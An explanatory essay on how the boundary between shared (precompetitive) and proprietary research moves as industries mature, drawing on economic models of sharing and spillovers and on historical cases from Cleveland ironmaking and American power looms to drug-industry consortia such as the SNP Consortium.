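# How the boundary of precompetitive research shifts as industries mature

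## What "precompetitive" means and who decides

Competing companies sometimes do research together. The large drug companies have done so on Alzheimer's disease since 2004 through the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which follows volunteers over time at academic medical centres. The initiative looks for biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body that indicate disease, drug response or drug harm, such as the level of a protein in spinal fluid or a pattern on a brain scan. Companies need biomarkers to tell whether the Alzheimer's drugs they are testing work. Vertinsky (2015) writes in *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competitive Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation* that no single company wanted to pay for working out how to collect and assess them, but all the major drug companies were happy to join a shared project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH)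 provided two-thirds of the original funding. Qualified researchers worldwide can get the scans and test results as soon as the initiative has them.

People in the industry call research precompetitive when rival firms are willing to do it together or share it because they expect no competitive advantage from keeping it private. Research is proprietary when a firm keeps the results secret, patents them or otherwise reserves them for itself. Firms usually carry out precompetitive research through a consortium, an organisation that several firms fund and govern together, often with public bodies. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) traces the first prominent consortia to the US computer industry of the 1980s. A survey published in 2010 counted fifty significant precompetitive collaborations in drugs and biotechnology alone.

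A firm deciding whether to share a result has to weigh the result's shared value against its exclusive value. Shared value is what the result is worth to the firm even when all its rivals have it. For example, a good biomarker might let a company abandon a failing drug a year early, which saves a year of trial costs whether or not competitors have the biomarker too. Exclusive value is what the result is worth to the firm because its rivals lack it, and the firm loses this value by sharing. If being the only company with the biomarker would also bring its next drug to market ahead of a competitor's, the extra profit is exclusive value. The companies in the Alzheimer's initiative behaved as though the exclusive value of its results was small. However, the shared data come from the initiative's own study and exclude what companies learn from trials of their own drugs.

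### Three ways of drawing the line

"Precompetitive" has no generally accepted definition. The law professors Contreras and Vertinsky collected the definitions used by drug companies and US health agencies and sorted them by whether they emphasise the kind of activity or data, the rules for protecting and releasing results, or the people and organisations who take part.

When drug companies describe their own projects, they tend to define "precompetitive" by the kind of activity or data involved. Leaders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA, did the same when they called the sequence "fundamentally pre-competitive information". So does the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that people from AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Pfizer incorporated in 2008 and that now has more than 200 members. *Pre-competitive groups don't compete* (Macdonald, 2015) reports that the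 alliance described its remit as work on data that are "essential to innovation, but provide little competitive advantage". The alliance's current wording is stricter: it says it provides value for the industry "without yielding competitive advantage for individual organizations". The older version is probably closer to how companies behave, since very few results are worthless as secrets and a company may reasonably give up a small advantage to save a lot of money.

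US research agencies care more about releasing data. Under the NIH's 2014 policy on genomic data, basic sequence data are precompetitive, and the data and conclusions drawn directly from them should stay free of licensing requirements. Contreras and Vertinsky trace this practice to the Human Genome Project, whose laboratories had to publish human sequence within 24 hours of producing it.

Definitions by participant class research as precompetitive when companies that ordinarily compete work on it together, usually with a university or a government agency. This is the loosest criterion, partly because academics use the word differently. In *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), the Institute of Medicine's record of a July 2010 workshop, Neal Cohen of the University of California, San Francisco, warned that "precompetitive has a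 very different meaning" in a university. To an outsider, most university work would probably look precompetitive.

Janet Woodcock, then in charge of drug evaluation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used all three criteria in a 2010 article, *Precompetitive Research: A New Prescription for Drug Development?*, which Contreras and Vertinsky quote. She described precompetitive research as science that commercial competitors do together and intend to publish. She placed it within translational research, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments, and limited it to "improving the tools and techniques needed for successful translation" rather than developing a specific product. The distinction between tools and products is the most restrictive of the three criteria. Under Woodcock's definition, competitors who collaborate on a drug and publish their findings about it would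 still not be doing precompetitive research.

### Basic research, standards and the public domain

Precompetitive research overlaps with several more familiar things, and it is easy to mistake it for one of them.

Much precompetitive work is basic research, which aims at understanding with no particular use in view, but it can also include late-stage antibiotic trials, which are about as close to a finished product as a drug company's research gets. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, reported that drug companies had recently extended the precompetitive space to clinical studies, and even to the late trials before a product's approval, in fields where industry needs an extra incentive to take part. Their example was a European programme against drug-resistant bacteria with a budget of up to €500 million.

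A technical standard such as Wi-Fi or USB is a common specification that lets different vendors' products work together. Firms can agree on one without discovering anything. In 1999, drug and computing firms in the SNP Consortium began paying for a map of human gene variants. The project produced a great many discoveries but no specification for products to meet. Some projects do both, and the Pistoia Alliance spends much of its effort on data standards.

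Rivals can share a result without making it public. SEMATECH, the consortium that US chipmakers set up in 1987 to recover ground lost to Japan and other countries, let members patent inventions made there only if they shared them royalty-free with all the other members. Non-members got nothing under this arrangement, which the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* describes. Barrett (2023), in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, notes that people usually classify collaborations by whether participation and outputs are open or restricted. SEMATECH restricted both, while the Alzheimer's initiative opened its outputs. John Wagner of the drug company Merck opened the oncology workshop by citing SEMATECH as a precedent for precompetitive collaboration in medicine. However, SEMATECH's patented inventions would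 not qualify as precompetitive if public release were essential, as Woodcock's article and the NIH policy imply.

### A property of the research, or a choice by the industry?

The underlying question in these disagreements is whether "precompetitive" describes a property of the research or a decision about it. If it is a property, a well-informed outsider could detect it by looking at the work. Woodcock's distinction between tools and products suggests something like this view, as does the statement that genome sequence is "fundamentally" precompetitive. Contreras and Vertinsky see thinking in the drug industry moving towards treating it as a decision, so that the boundary becomes "an industry choice rather than an objective standard".

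Aidan Power, a Pfizer vice president, told a July 2010 workshop that a few years earlier his company would have considered the chemistry, execution and quality of its products competitive, but that even these might be open to collaboration. The Institute of Medicine records that at the same workshop Martin Yuille described how the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a European partnership between drug companies and public funders, decides what is precompetitive. People from different companies formulate the research topics, the industry side deals with issues such as intellectual property, and academic groups then respond. In practice, a topic counts as precompetitive if the companies propose it, so nobody has to define the term.

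A laboratory test that measures a biomarker is hard to classify under either account. For a drug company, the test is a tool. Vertinsky observes that academics, government and drug companies have mostly treated biomarker research as precompetitive because it comes before work on any specific drug candidate, but that companies hoping to sell diagnostic tests do not necessarily agree. Marcia Eisenberg, a senior vice president at LabCorp, one of the two large US diagnostics companies, explained why at the workshop. Diagnostics companies often use the same technologies, so their procedures distinguish them. Eisenberg said full openness about their tests would be difficult "because this is how we're competitive". Contreras and Vertinsky likewise observe that toolmakers compete intensely over many research tools that drug companies regard as common inputs.

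Exclusive access to the test is worth little to a company that sells drugs and a lot to one that sells tests, even though the test's chemistry and distance from basic science are the same for both. So whether research is precompetitive depends on more than the research itself, and at the least one has to specify for which company.

Calling it a choice does not resolve the difficulty either, because drug companies can agree to pool the test without reducing what LabCorp stands to lose if others copy it. When Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly offered to release his company's in-house software, he told the workshop that there was "no competitive disadvantage to us" in doing so. A firm that sold such software could hardly have said the same. Pooled work can even become a commercial product. One of the Pistoia Alliance's expert communities, on the handling and shipping of controlled substances, has spun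 out two commercial entities.

The companies that decide what is precompetitive also face limits. Several speakers at the workshop wanted rivals to share the work up to and including clinical proof of concept, the stage at which a drug first shows its intended effect in patients. Eck objected that if the drug succeeded it would immediately become generic, and no one would pay for the large phase III trials that follow. Companies could still have declared the work precompetitive, but they would have needed a way to finance those trials.

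It seems best, then, to treat "precompetitive" as a judgement by certain firms, at a certain time, that a result has too little exclusive value to be worth keeping to themselves. That value doesn't depend on their judgement, so they can get it wrong. People within a firm may also disagree. Eisenberg personally saw no problem with sharing much of what was in LabCorp's standard operating procedures, but expected the company's legal and compliance group to take a different view. When the workshop turned to patient samples and data, Eck suggested that a neutral third party might have to decide what to open.

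Vertinsky objects to leaving the judgement with the firms. If governments support only what companies already consider precompetitive, she argues, public partnerships end up in areas where sharing already occurs and miss the areas where it is badly needed but unlikely. This is a serious problem for policy, though the Alzheimer's initiative suggests that it is only a partial one. The companies there were willing to share the work, but none was willing to start it, and public money got it started.

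### Definitions in law

Legislators have tried to define "precompetitive" by stage of work, mostly to decide which research governments may subsidise. The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994), in force from January 1995, defined "pre-competitive development activity" in its part on "non-actionable" subsidies, broadly those that other member countries agreed not to challenge. The provision lapsed at the end of 1999.

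The European Union had meanwhile revised its own rules on state aid for research, partly to take account of the WTO agreement, according to CORDIS's *Community framework for state aid for research and development*. The resulting definition of "pre-competitive development" reappears in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 364/2004* (2004), which applied to small and medium-sized firms. The term means turning the results of industrial research into a plan or design for a new or improved product, process or service, up to and including a first prototype "which could not be used commercially". Governments could normally cover up to 100% of the cost of fundamental research, 60% of industrial research and 35% of pre-competitive development.

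This differs greatly from what the drug industry means. Woodcock excluded the design of a particular product. The regulation used "precompetitive" to describe how far work was from the market, and it did not require firms to share anything with rivals. A firm working alone and in secret could therefore qualify, and governments could also help it pay to patent the results.

The European Commission's *Community Framework for State Aid for Research and Development and Innovation* (2006) replaced "precompetitive development activity" with a broader category, "experimental development". The new category could include a commercially usable prototype if it was necessarily the final commercial product and cost too much to build for demonstration alone. A project too commercial for the old category could therefore qualify under the new one with no change in the engineering, because the Commission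 had decided to bring certain innovation activities within the rules.

In the United States, the term "precompetitive" entered technology policy without acquiring a meaning in antitrust law, which prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition. In *The Advanced Technology Program*, Belanger, Uriano and Kammer (1991) described a new Commerce Department scheme to fund "pre-competitive, generic technologies" in partnership with industry. In 2016, Contreras and Vertinsky could find no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance, consent decree or court decision that had ever defined the term or recognised it as a category. Even so, drug companies and the agencies that encouraged them to collaborate were increasingly acting as if the label protected them.

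## What moves the line, and in which direction

If calling research precompetitive is a judgement that its exclusive value is small, the line between shared and proprietary work should move when that value changes, or when sharing saves firms more or less money than before. In several well-documented industries, firms shared less as the industry matured. The usual claim, which may be true of some industries, is that firms start to share work they once kept to themselves. A small calculation helps to explain why sharing declined in the documented cases.

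### A rule for sharing

Suppose n firms all need the same research result, and any of them could produce it alone at a cost of C. If they work together, each pays C/n plus a coordination cost K for lawyers, meetings and the delay in reaching agreement. Sharing therefore saves each firm C(1 − 1/n) − K.

In return, the firm gives up the chance of having the result to itself. Let p be its chance of ending up as the sole holder if it goes alone, and let A, the edge, be the extra profit that sole possession would bring. On average the firm gives up pA, so it gains by sharing when

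pA < C(1 − 1/n) − K

The result's shared value does not appear in the inequality, because the firm gets it either way.

If five firms share a project that costs 100, and coordination costs each firm 10, each saves 100 × 0.8 − 10 = 70. A firm with an even chance of being sole holder (p = 0.5) and an edge of 200 (A = 200) would give up 100 by sharing, so it keeps the work to itself. If the edge were only 80, the firm would give up 40, so it would share. It would also share if the edge were 200 but the project cost 300, because the saving would rise to 230. These numbers are illustrative, and a real firm would struggle to estimate p or A with any confidence.

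Firms in the same industry will also draw the line in different places. If the project is again set at 100, a leader with a 0.9 chance of being sole holder keeps anything with an edge above about 78, while a laggard with a 0.1 chance shares anything with an edge below 700. Research with an edge between those figures is precompetitive to the laggard and proprietary to the leader, so one would expect laggards to propose the most ambitious consortia.

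Firms can also misjudge p. At most one firm can be the sole holder, so the true chances across five firms add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.2. If all five put their own chance at 0.5, they are overconfident as a group, and at an edge of 200 they will all keep work that, on average, they would do better to share.

The rule leaves out several things, and the biggest is probably the loss a firm suffers when a rival is the sole holder. If that happens with probability q and costs the firm B, then pA on the left becomes pA − qB. For a laggard with p = 0.1, q = 0.6 and both A and B at 200, the left side is −100, so the firm would want to join even a consortium that cost it somewhat more than doing the work alone.

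The rule also assumes that a firm which does not share will do the project itself. None of the drug companies in the Alzheimer's initiative was going to do that, so their alternative was no result at all. In that case the edge drops out of the rule, and a firm only needs the result to be worth more than C/n + K. Finally, the rule treats shared value as fixed. If every firm gets a cheaper way of making the same product, competition may push the price down until customers get almost all of the benefit.

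Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, proposed a similar rule after interviewing managers at eleven US steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded process know-how with others, sometimes with direct competitors, and some trained a competitor's workers for free. In the rule, R is what a piece of know-how earns a firm that has traded it, and ΔR is the extra the firm would earn by not trading. When two firms deal with each other repeatedly and each has something the other lacks, trading pays if R is larger than ΔR. The rule omits project costs because the knowledge already exists. Von Hippel thinks most know-how meets the condition, because a competent engineer could work it out again given time and money.

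The engineers sometimes misjudged what to share. For several years, one firm was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

In aerospace, the line can move back and forth within months. Engineers told von Hippel and his students that they share most know-how freely, stop when a competition for an important government contract is near, and start again once the government has awarded it. The knowledge itself doesn't change, but just before a bid a rival has no time to work it out independently, so having it alone becomes much more valuable.

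### Spillovers

In practice, the results a firm keeps to itself leak gradually, through suppliers, departing employees and products that competitors take apart. The discussion so far has assumed instead that a firm either has a result to itself or doesn't. The part of the benefit that reaches other firms without payment is called a spillover. Most later models of joint research derive from the one in D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988).

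Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Each firm first decides how much research to do, x, and then how much to produce. One unit of research cuts the firm's own cost per item by one unit and its rival's by β. The spillover, β, lies between 0 (nothing leaks) and 1 (everything does). Each unit of research costs more than the last, so x units cost γx²/2.

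One solves the model from the end. If the price is a − bQ at a total output of Q, and c is the cost per item before any research, then firm i will produce

[(a − c) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

where xⱼ is the rival's research. When β is above one half, the last term is positive, and the rival's research raises firm i's output. When β is below one half, the rival's research lowers it, because the cost advantage that the rival gains outweighs whatever leaks. Firms that set their research budgets separately ignore this effect on each other. Firms that set them jointly take it into account, so they do more research than before if β is above one half and less if it is below.

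Each firm's research is (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] when the firms decide separately and (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] when they decide jointly, where β is the spillover. With a − c = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, a spillover of 0.2 gives about 26 units of research separately and 16 jointly, while a spillover of 0.8 gives about 18 and 31. Cooperation changes output in the same direction as research, so customers also gain from it when spillovers are high.

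In the model, firms never lose by cooperating, because they could always agree on the budgets they would have chosen separately. One half is therefore not the point at which they begin to want to cooperate. The threshold matters to everyone else because, below it, firms that set budgets together profit by cutting research.

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the two firms coordinate their research budgets but don't share results. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, distinguish this from information sharing, in which firms pool results and avoid paying for the same work twice. A joint laboratory that gives every member all its results raises the spillover between them to 1. In the models Flamm and Wang review, effective research (a firm's own plus whatever reaches it from others) is highest of any arrangement when the members of such a laboratory commit to a joint budget, and lowest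 when each decides for itself what to contribute, since each can then rely on the others' money.

Spillovers also affect where the line falls. A firm whose results leak quickly is unlikely to remain their sole holder, and its edge does not last, so pA is small and it loses little by sharing. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that generic, precompetitive research leaks more than applied development. They added that the spillover depends on the product and on the contract between the firms, and that it can change over time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run joint and private research side by side. With two firms, the joint share is between 20% and 80% of their research, and it grows with the spillover.

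Flamm and Wang describe a case in which sharing projects leads firms to do more research of their own. Two companies need the results of the same three preliminary projects before either can develop its own product. Suppose each preliminary project costs 20, and each product costs 50 to develop and brings in 100. A company working alone would spend 110 to earn 100, so it doesn't start. If the two companies split the preliminary work, each spends 30 + 50 = 80, and both go ahead with separate, proprietary products. Flamm and Wang offer this as a plausible account of SEMATECH, the US chipmakers' consortium, without claiming to have shown that it is true. If they are right, a longer list of shared projects doesn't mean that firms have stopped competing on research.

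### Assets that rivals lack

A firm loses less by sharing a result when it has other ways to profit from it, such as factories, distribution networks and after-sales service. The economist David Teece called these complementary assets in his 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation*. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profits from an invention tend to go to whoever owns these assets, who may not be the inventor. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner but soon lost its lead to competitors, including General Electric, that were better placed to sell and service medical equipment.

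Large drug companies have assets of this kind. Cockburn (2005), in *Blurred Boundaries*, describes how they came to rely on biotechnology firms for research tools and candidate drugs, while having their own capacity for clinical development, regulatory work, manufacturing and marketing. By the early 2000s, drugs that originated in biotechnology firms reportedly made up 25% to 40% of the large companies' sales. Such a company can let others have much of the early science and still be one of the few able to take a drug to market.

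Strong complementary assets can make a firm more willing to share research, because they let it earn something from a result that everyone has. But they can also make sole possession more valuable, since a process that saves a dollar an item is worth ten times as much to a company that sells ten million items as to one that sells a million. The similarity of rivals' assets is probably a better guide to whether they will share. If rivals have equally good factories and sales forces, these give none of them an advantage, and knowledge may be the only thing left to compete over.

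### The argument from maturity

The claim that firms share more as their industry ages rests on three premises. First, research costs rise as the easy problems run out. Second, a firm's lead from a new result doesn't last as long, because more firms have the skill to copy it quickly. Third, competition shifts from the underlying technology to products, manufacturing and service, so the technology alone earns a firm less. In the rule, C rises while p and A fall.

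Figures for the drug industry seem to support the premise about costs. Cockburn reports that US-based companies roughly doubled their research spending between 1995 and 2002, to about $32 billion, while the FDA's approvals of new drugs fell from 56 in 1996 to 17 in 2002. Cockburn warns against reading much into this, since new drugs come from research that stretches back decades. A more basic difficulty is that rising costs favour sharing only if the prize does not rise with them. If the cost in the first example doubles to 200 and the edge doubles to 400, the firm still keeps the work, because keeping it yields 200 and sharing it yields 150, compared with 100 and 70 before.

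Competitive advantages are plausibly short-lived wherever skilled people move between firms, but how long an advantage lasts is a poor measure of its value. The aerospace engineers' know-how put their firms ahead for only a few months, but a contract was decided during that time.

*Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (Abernathy and Utterback, 1978) is the standard reference for the industry life cycle, which describes how rivalry changes as an industry matures. In a young industry, firms try many designs and compete on what the product can do. Eventually a dominant design emerges, changes to the product become smaller, and firms compete more on price. Innovation shifts towards the manufacturing process, which becomes more specialised and needs more capital.

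This fits the idea that a product's basic design becomes common property, but it fits less well with the idea that mature firms will share research in general. If firms compete on cost, each wants to keep a cheaper process to itself. We would therefore expect process research to become more proprietary as an industry matures, yet the members of SEMATECH chose to pool it. The life cycle may well explain how the focus of competition shifts, but it doesn't follow that firms will share research in areas where they no longer compete, or that they ever stop competing on manufacturing.

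### Industries that shared first

Economic historians have found several industries in which competitors shared technical knowledge freely at an early stage. Allen's *Collective invention* (1983) first identified the practice, among ironmakers in the Cleveland district of northern England between 1850 and 1875. As Nuvolari (2001) summarises in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, the firms spent little on research, but they told each other how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces ran. Builders could then improve a little on existing designs each time, so furnaces grew taller, the air blast grew hotter and iron took less fuel to make.

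Allen found it "extremely puzzling" that firms gave this information even to potential entrants, since faster progress would lower the price of iron and their own income. Von Hippel suspects that they held some of it back. Ironmakers may have traded their best know-how privately and published it only when it had lost its value, which would be hard to detect in written records. Either way, the sharing in Cleveland went on for 25 years. The evidence that sharing can stop comes from other industries.

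*Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019) offers a solution to Allen's puzzle that also predicts when firms will stop sharing. Suppose that, leaving aside the cost of capital, cloth costs 10 cents a yard to make on a handloom and 6 cents on a power loom. There are too few power looms to supply everyone, so handloom weavers stay in business and the price stays around 10 cents. A mill with power looms therefore makes 4 cents a yard. If it finds an improvement that cuts its cost to 5 cents, it will make 5 cents a yard whether or not the other power-loom mills copy the improvement. Sharing costs it nothing, and the other mills may offer something in return.

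Once power looms can supply the whole market, competition among the mills pushes the price down to 6 cents. A mill that keeps the improvement to itself now makes 1 cent a yard, but if it shares the improvement, the price falls to 5 cents and it makes nothing. In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, a patent on an improvement is worth more than four times as much after the new technology replaces the old as it is while the two coexist.

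The model depends on some bottleneck that keeps the new technology from spreading at once. In the American cotton industry, the bottleneck was skilled people, since few mechanics could build and install power looms and few managers could run a mill that used them. William Gilmour did not patent his 1817 loom design, which came to dominate the industry, and charged another mechanic $10 for the drawings. The Boston Manufacturing Company did patent its looms, but soon lost interest. Between 1817 and 1823 it earned $8,354 from patent licences on textile equipment and paid $718,000 in dividends, mostly from making cloth.

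By 1833 power looms had completely replaced handlooms and British imports of coarse cloth. Bessen and Nuvolari find a statistical break in the number of loom patents that year, and inventors patented all the significant loom inventions of the 1840s and 1850s. The mills still exchanged some knowledge at trade association meetings, but they no longer shared designs freely.

Around 1820 the Boston company sold machinery for about 50% more than its direct costs. By the late 1830s its successor was contracting for a profit of 5% to 10%. These firms shared less as their margins fell, although advocates of the maturity argument might expect the opposite. A firm that earns almost nothing on the common technology can still gain a large advantage from an improvement that nobody else has, and it has more reason to want one.

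American steelmakers followed a similar course after they adopted the Bessemer process, which made steel by blowing air through molten iron. From 1866 they held the main patents in a pool that licensed newcomers cheaply, gave them plans for a plant and trained their staff. Leading engineers from competing mills met often, according to one of them, "as a band of loving brothers". Between 1867 and 1877 the price of steel rail, minus the cost of its pig iron, fell from $122 to $27. In 1877 the mills formed a new pool, restricted it to companies already making Bessemer steel and stopped advertising for members.

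The timing doesn't quite fit the model. In 1877 steel had only 57% of the American rail market and still cost 29% more than iron rail, so iron had some years left. The mills may have closed the pool because they expected iron's decline. Newly arrived profits were not the reason, since the Edgar Thomson works had earned 20% to 30% a year on its capital from 1876 to 1878, and the cotton mills had been profitable throughout their sharing years.

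Aviation best fits the idea that firms stop sharing research when there is money to make. Before 1900, experimenters wrote to one another, visited, and copied earlier designs. They took out hundreds of patents but treated them like publications, according to Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*. Few of them seem to have thought of starting a business. Their rewards were credit and progress on a problem they cared about, which a rule based only on profit leaves out.

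WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* describes how the Wright brothers withdrew from this community once they realised that their invention could work and had commercial potential. They applied for a patent in 1903. Octave Chanute, whose design they had drawn on, criticised them for learning from the community and then refusing to share with it. In 1908 the public saw aeroplanes fly at exhibitions, and manufacturers started up in several countries.

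Aviation's shift from an open phase to an industrial one took time. Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, finds that companies filed few aeronautical patents until the First World War, when they filed a quarter of them. By then they were earning real revenue from military sales. Meyer also notes that economists have done little to model this kind of shift. More recently, some AI companies similarly published less about their methods once their models had become products.

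Steam engine development in the Cornish mines went from closed to open. The mines needed engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive in Cornwall. James Watt's patent of 1769, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered an engine that used much less coal. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged the mines a third of what they saved on fuel and refused to license other engineers who wanted to improve the design. The mines neglected their engines for a decade after the patent expired, and sharing began only in 1811, when a group of mine managers started publishing a monthly report on each engine's design and performance. After that, engineers rarely patented their inventions. By 1844 the best Cornish engines could raise more than twice as much water with a bushel of coal as the best of 1821.

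High profits did not end the sharing in Cornwall either. The Tresavean mine returned 2,000% to its investors in 1833. Nuvolari gives more weight to who owned the mines. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbouring mine got a better engine. The mines also hired engineers job by job, so good engineers had reason to want their results published. Performance slipped after the 1850s, but by then copper mining was in decline, and most improvements had come when new engines were built. The reports continued until 1904.

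In drug research, the line has moved both ways at once. In the 1960s and 1970s, companies could get much basic science free from journals and conferences. Since then, as Cockburn recounts, changes in patent law and practice have made gene sequences, cell receptors and other fundamental findings patentable, and new laws have encouraged universities to commercialise publicly funded research. Firms selling research tools became intermediaries between the universities and the drug companies. Over the same decades, many commercial laboratories also adopted the academic practices of collaboration, peer review and publication. Most of the large drug companies were already many decades old when these changes began.

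### What predicts movement better than age

The table below lists the cases by the age of the technology or industry at the time. In the three youngest, the line moved towards proprietary work, but all three had begun with extensive sharing, so it could hardly have moved the other way. In the older cases, the line moved in no consistent direction.

| Case | Age when the line moved | Direction | What had changed |
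|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | About 5 years | Towards proprietary | Buyers appeared |
| US Bessemer steel | About 10 years | Towards proprietary | Steel overtook iron in the rail market |
| US power looms | About 16 years | Towards proprietary | Handlooms and coarse imports disappeared |
| Aerospace know-how | Decades | Back and forth | A contract competition began or ended |
| Cornish pumping engines | About 100 years | Towards shared | Watt's patent had expired and mine managers began publishing results |
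| Drug research | Many decades | Both | Patent law changed and toolmakers entered |

The most useful predictor of whether firms will share a result seems to be whether being the only one to have it would let a firm take sales from others that use the same technology. It would have made little difference to a cotton mill in the 1820s, because every power-loom mill could already sell all the cloth it had the workers to make. The early flying-machine experimenters had no customers to take from each other. Firms became more guarded when the labor shortage eased or when customers arrived. This can happen in an industry's first decade or much later, and someone who follows the market can often predict it.

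The value of an edge also depends on timing, which the rule's single number for A doesn't show. An edge is worth most when rivals can't reproduce the result before the next event that decides who gets the business. For the aerospace firms, this event was a government award. In other industries, it could be a new product generation or a regulator's decision. Firms in industries with such events might share one kind of result one year and withhold the same kind the next.

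Ownership and the law also move the line, though they have less to do with the market. When the same investors hold stakes in competing firms, as in Cornwall, they gain little if one firm profits at another's expense. The law matters because it determines whether a firm can exclude its rivals. Watt's patent kept Cornish engine design closed for a generation, and gene patents made basic biology proprietary even though the biology had not changed. However, the Cornish engineers went on sharing for decades while patents were available to them, so the law probably has more effect on what firms can keep to themselves than on what they want to.

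These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, most of which historians chose because the sharing was striking. Industries that were secretive from the start are missing. Bessen and Nuvolari say that other factors probably contributed when the cotton mills stopped sharing. None of these studies measured p or A directly.

Age can still matter indirectly, but its effects do not all favour sharing. Mature industries often consolidate. Suppose mergers reduce the five firms in the first example to two. Each now saves 100 × 0.5 − 10 = 40 by sharing, down from 70, because only one other firm remains to share the cost. A firm with p = 0.5 and an edge of 80, which would have shared before the mergers, no longer gains by doing so. Negotiating with one partner is presumably cheaper than negotiating with four, which offsets part of the loss. But even with no coordination cost the saving would be only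 50, and with only one competitor, each firm's chance of being the sole holder has probably risen.

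## Drug research: from shared gene maps to shared biomarkers, targets and compounds

Drug companies have gradually moved the boundary of precompetitive research closer to the finished product. In BioCentury's *Making the case for precompetitive clinical development* in 2011, Chas Bountra, chief scientist of the Structural Genomics Consortium, counted the human gene sequence as precompetitive from 1999, protein structures from 2003 and chemical probes from 2009. A chemical probe is a compound that acts on one particular protein, so that researchers can see what the protein does. Bountra wanted companies to share phase II trials next, the stage at which a company usually finds out whether a drug works in patients.

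Companies did not take that last step, and the first was harder than it sounds. In 1999, ten of the largest drug companies were so worried about other people patenting human genetic data that they paid for a consortium to prevent such patents, although Bountra recalled that "everyone accepted" the gene sequence as precompetitive that year.

### A gene map that nobody could patent

A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place where one letter of the DNA sequence differs from person to person. SNPs occur once every 300 to 1,000 letters on average. Researchers use them as markers. If people with a disease tend to share a particular SNP, a nearby gene may be involved. The same method can help explain why a drug works in only some patients.

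The SNP Consortium planned to spend $45 million over two years on a map of these markers. Contreras and Vertinsky report that the ten drug companies contributed about $3 million each. The other members were the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, and, from November 1999, IBM and Motorola. The consortium aimed to find up to 300,000 SNPs and map at least half of them. By 2001 researchers had mapped 1.4 million, partly because the Human Genome Project supplied more data than expected.

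The members got no early access, so each company paid $3 million for a map that competitors outside the consortium received free on the same day. The payment gave each company some assurance that the map would exist and that no one could charge for it. A whole-genome study needs thousands of markers, and if different firms had owned them, a drug company might have had to negotiate many licences.

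The consortium published the SNPs to keep others from patenting them, because nobody can validly patent something that is already public. It first forbade the university laboratories that did the work to patent what they found, then put every SNP into public databases. This made the SNPs prior art, the existing knowledge against which an examiner judges whether a claimed invention is new. But examiners often found it inconvenient to search databases outside the patent office, and it could be hard to prove when a record had appeared in one, so someone else might still have obtained a patent on a SNP that the consortium had found first.

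So the consortium also filed its own patent applications listing all the newly mapped SNPs, though it never meant to own the patents. This put the SNPs in the US Patent and Trademark Office's own files with a clear date. At first the consortium converted the applications into statutory invention registrations, which put an invention on record without giving anyone the right to exclude others. Then a 1999 law required the office to publish most ordinary applications after eighteen months, so the consortium could wait for publication and then abandon the application. Contreras was the consortium's lawyer and oversaw this strategy, so the description is first-hand but not impartial.

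Members shared the map but could still patent any test or drug they discovered with its help.

A firm that owned the markers on the map could have charged for them, so the members paid lawyers to make sure that nobody, including themselves, could do so. Companies can therefore sometimes make research precompetitive by preventing anyone from owning the results, without waiting for the advantage of ownership to shrink. A firm that hoped to sell the markers would have seen this as an attack on its business.

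In 1999 Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome asked people at other drug companies whether an arrangement like the SNP Consortium might suit protein structures. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *How did the SGC get formed?*, the SNP Consortium's success inspired the idea, which led to the SGC.

### Markers of harm

Between 1976 and 2007, 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons. Some had caused liver damage, severe rashes or irregular heartbeats that clinical trials had not fully revealed. Genes probably make some people more vulnerable to such reactions, and a company that knew which genes were involved could warn doctors or change the drug.

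Six drug companies launched the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium in 2007 to look for these genetic variants. Three more companies and the Wellcome Trust joined after a first round of research, and the FDA took part as an observer and adviser but not a member. As Contreras and Vertinsky explain, the cases are rare and scattered around the world, doctors often misdiagnose them, and several chemically related drugs can cause the same reaction. One company sees only a few of the patients, and some of the others will have taken a competitor's drug. A company would therefore have struggled to do this research alone, however much it spent.

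The consortium copied the SNP Consortium's strategy of filing patent applications and abandoning them after publication. It went further by requiring people who used its data to agree not to patent any marker or genetic association that the data disclosed, or take out other patents that would block access to it. Discoveries further downstream could still be patented.

Companies would rather detect harm before a drug reaches patients, so they turned to the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, where drug companies share the safety tests they have developed in-house and try out each other's. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works in partnership with the FDA, runs the consortium. The institute usually aims for qualification, a regulator's decision that companies may rely on a biomarker for a stated use in drug development. According to Barrett, the institute gathers data and expertise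 from its members and builds agreement among scientists from industry and universities, while the FDA takes part and comments on successive versions. The institute then formally applies for qualification.

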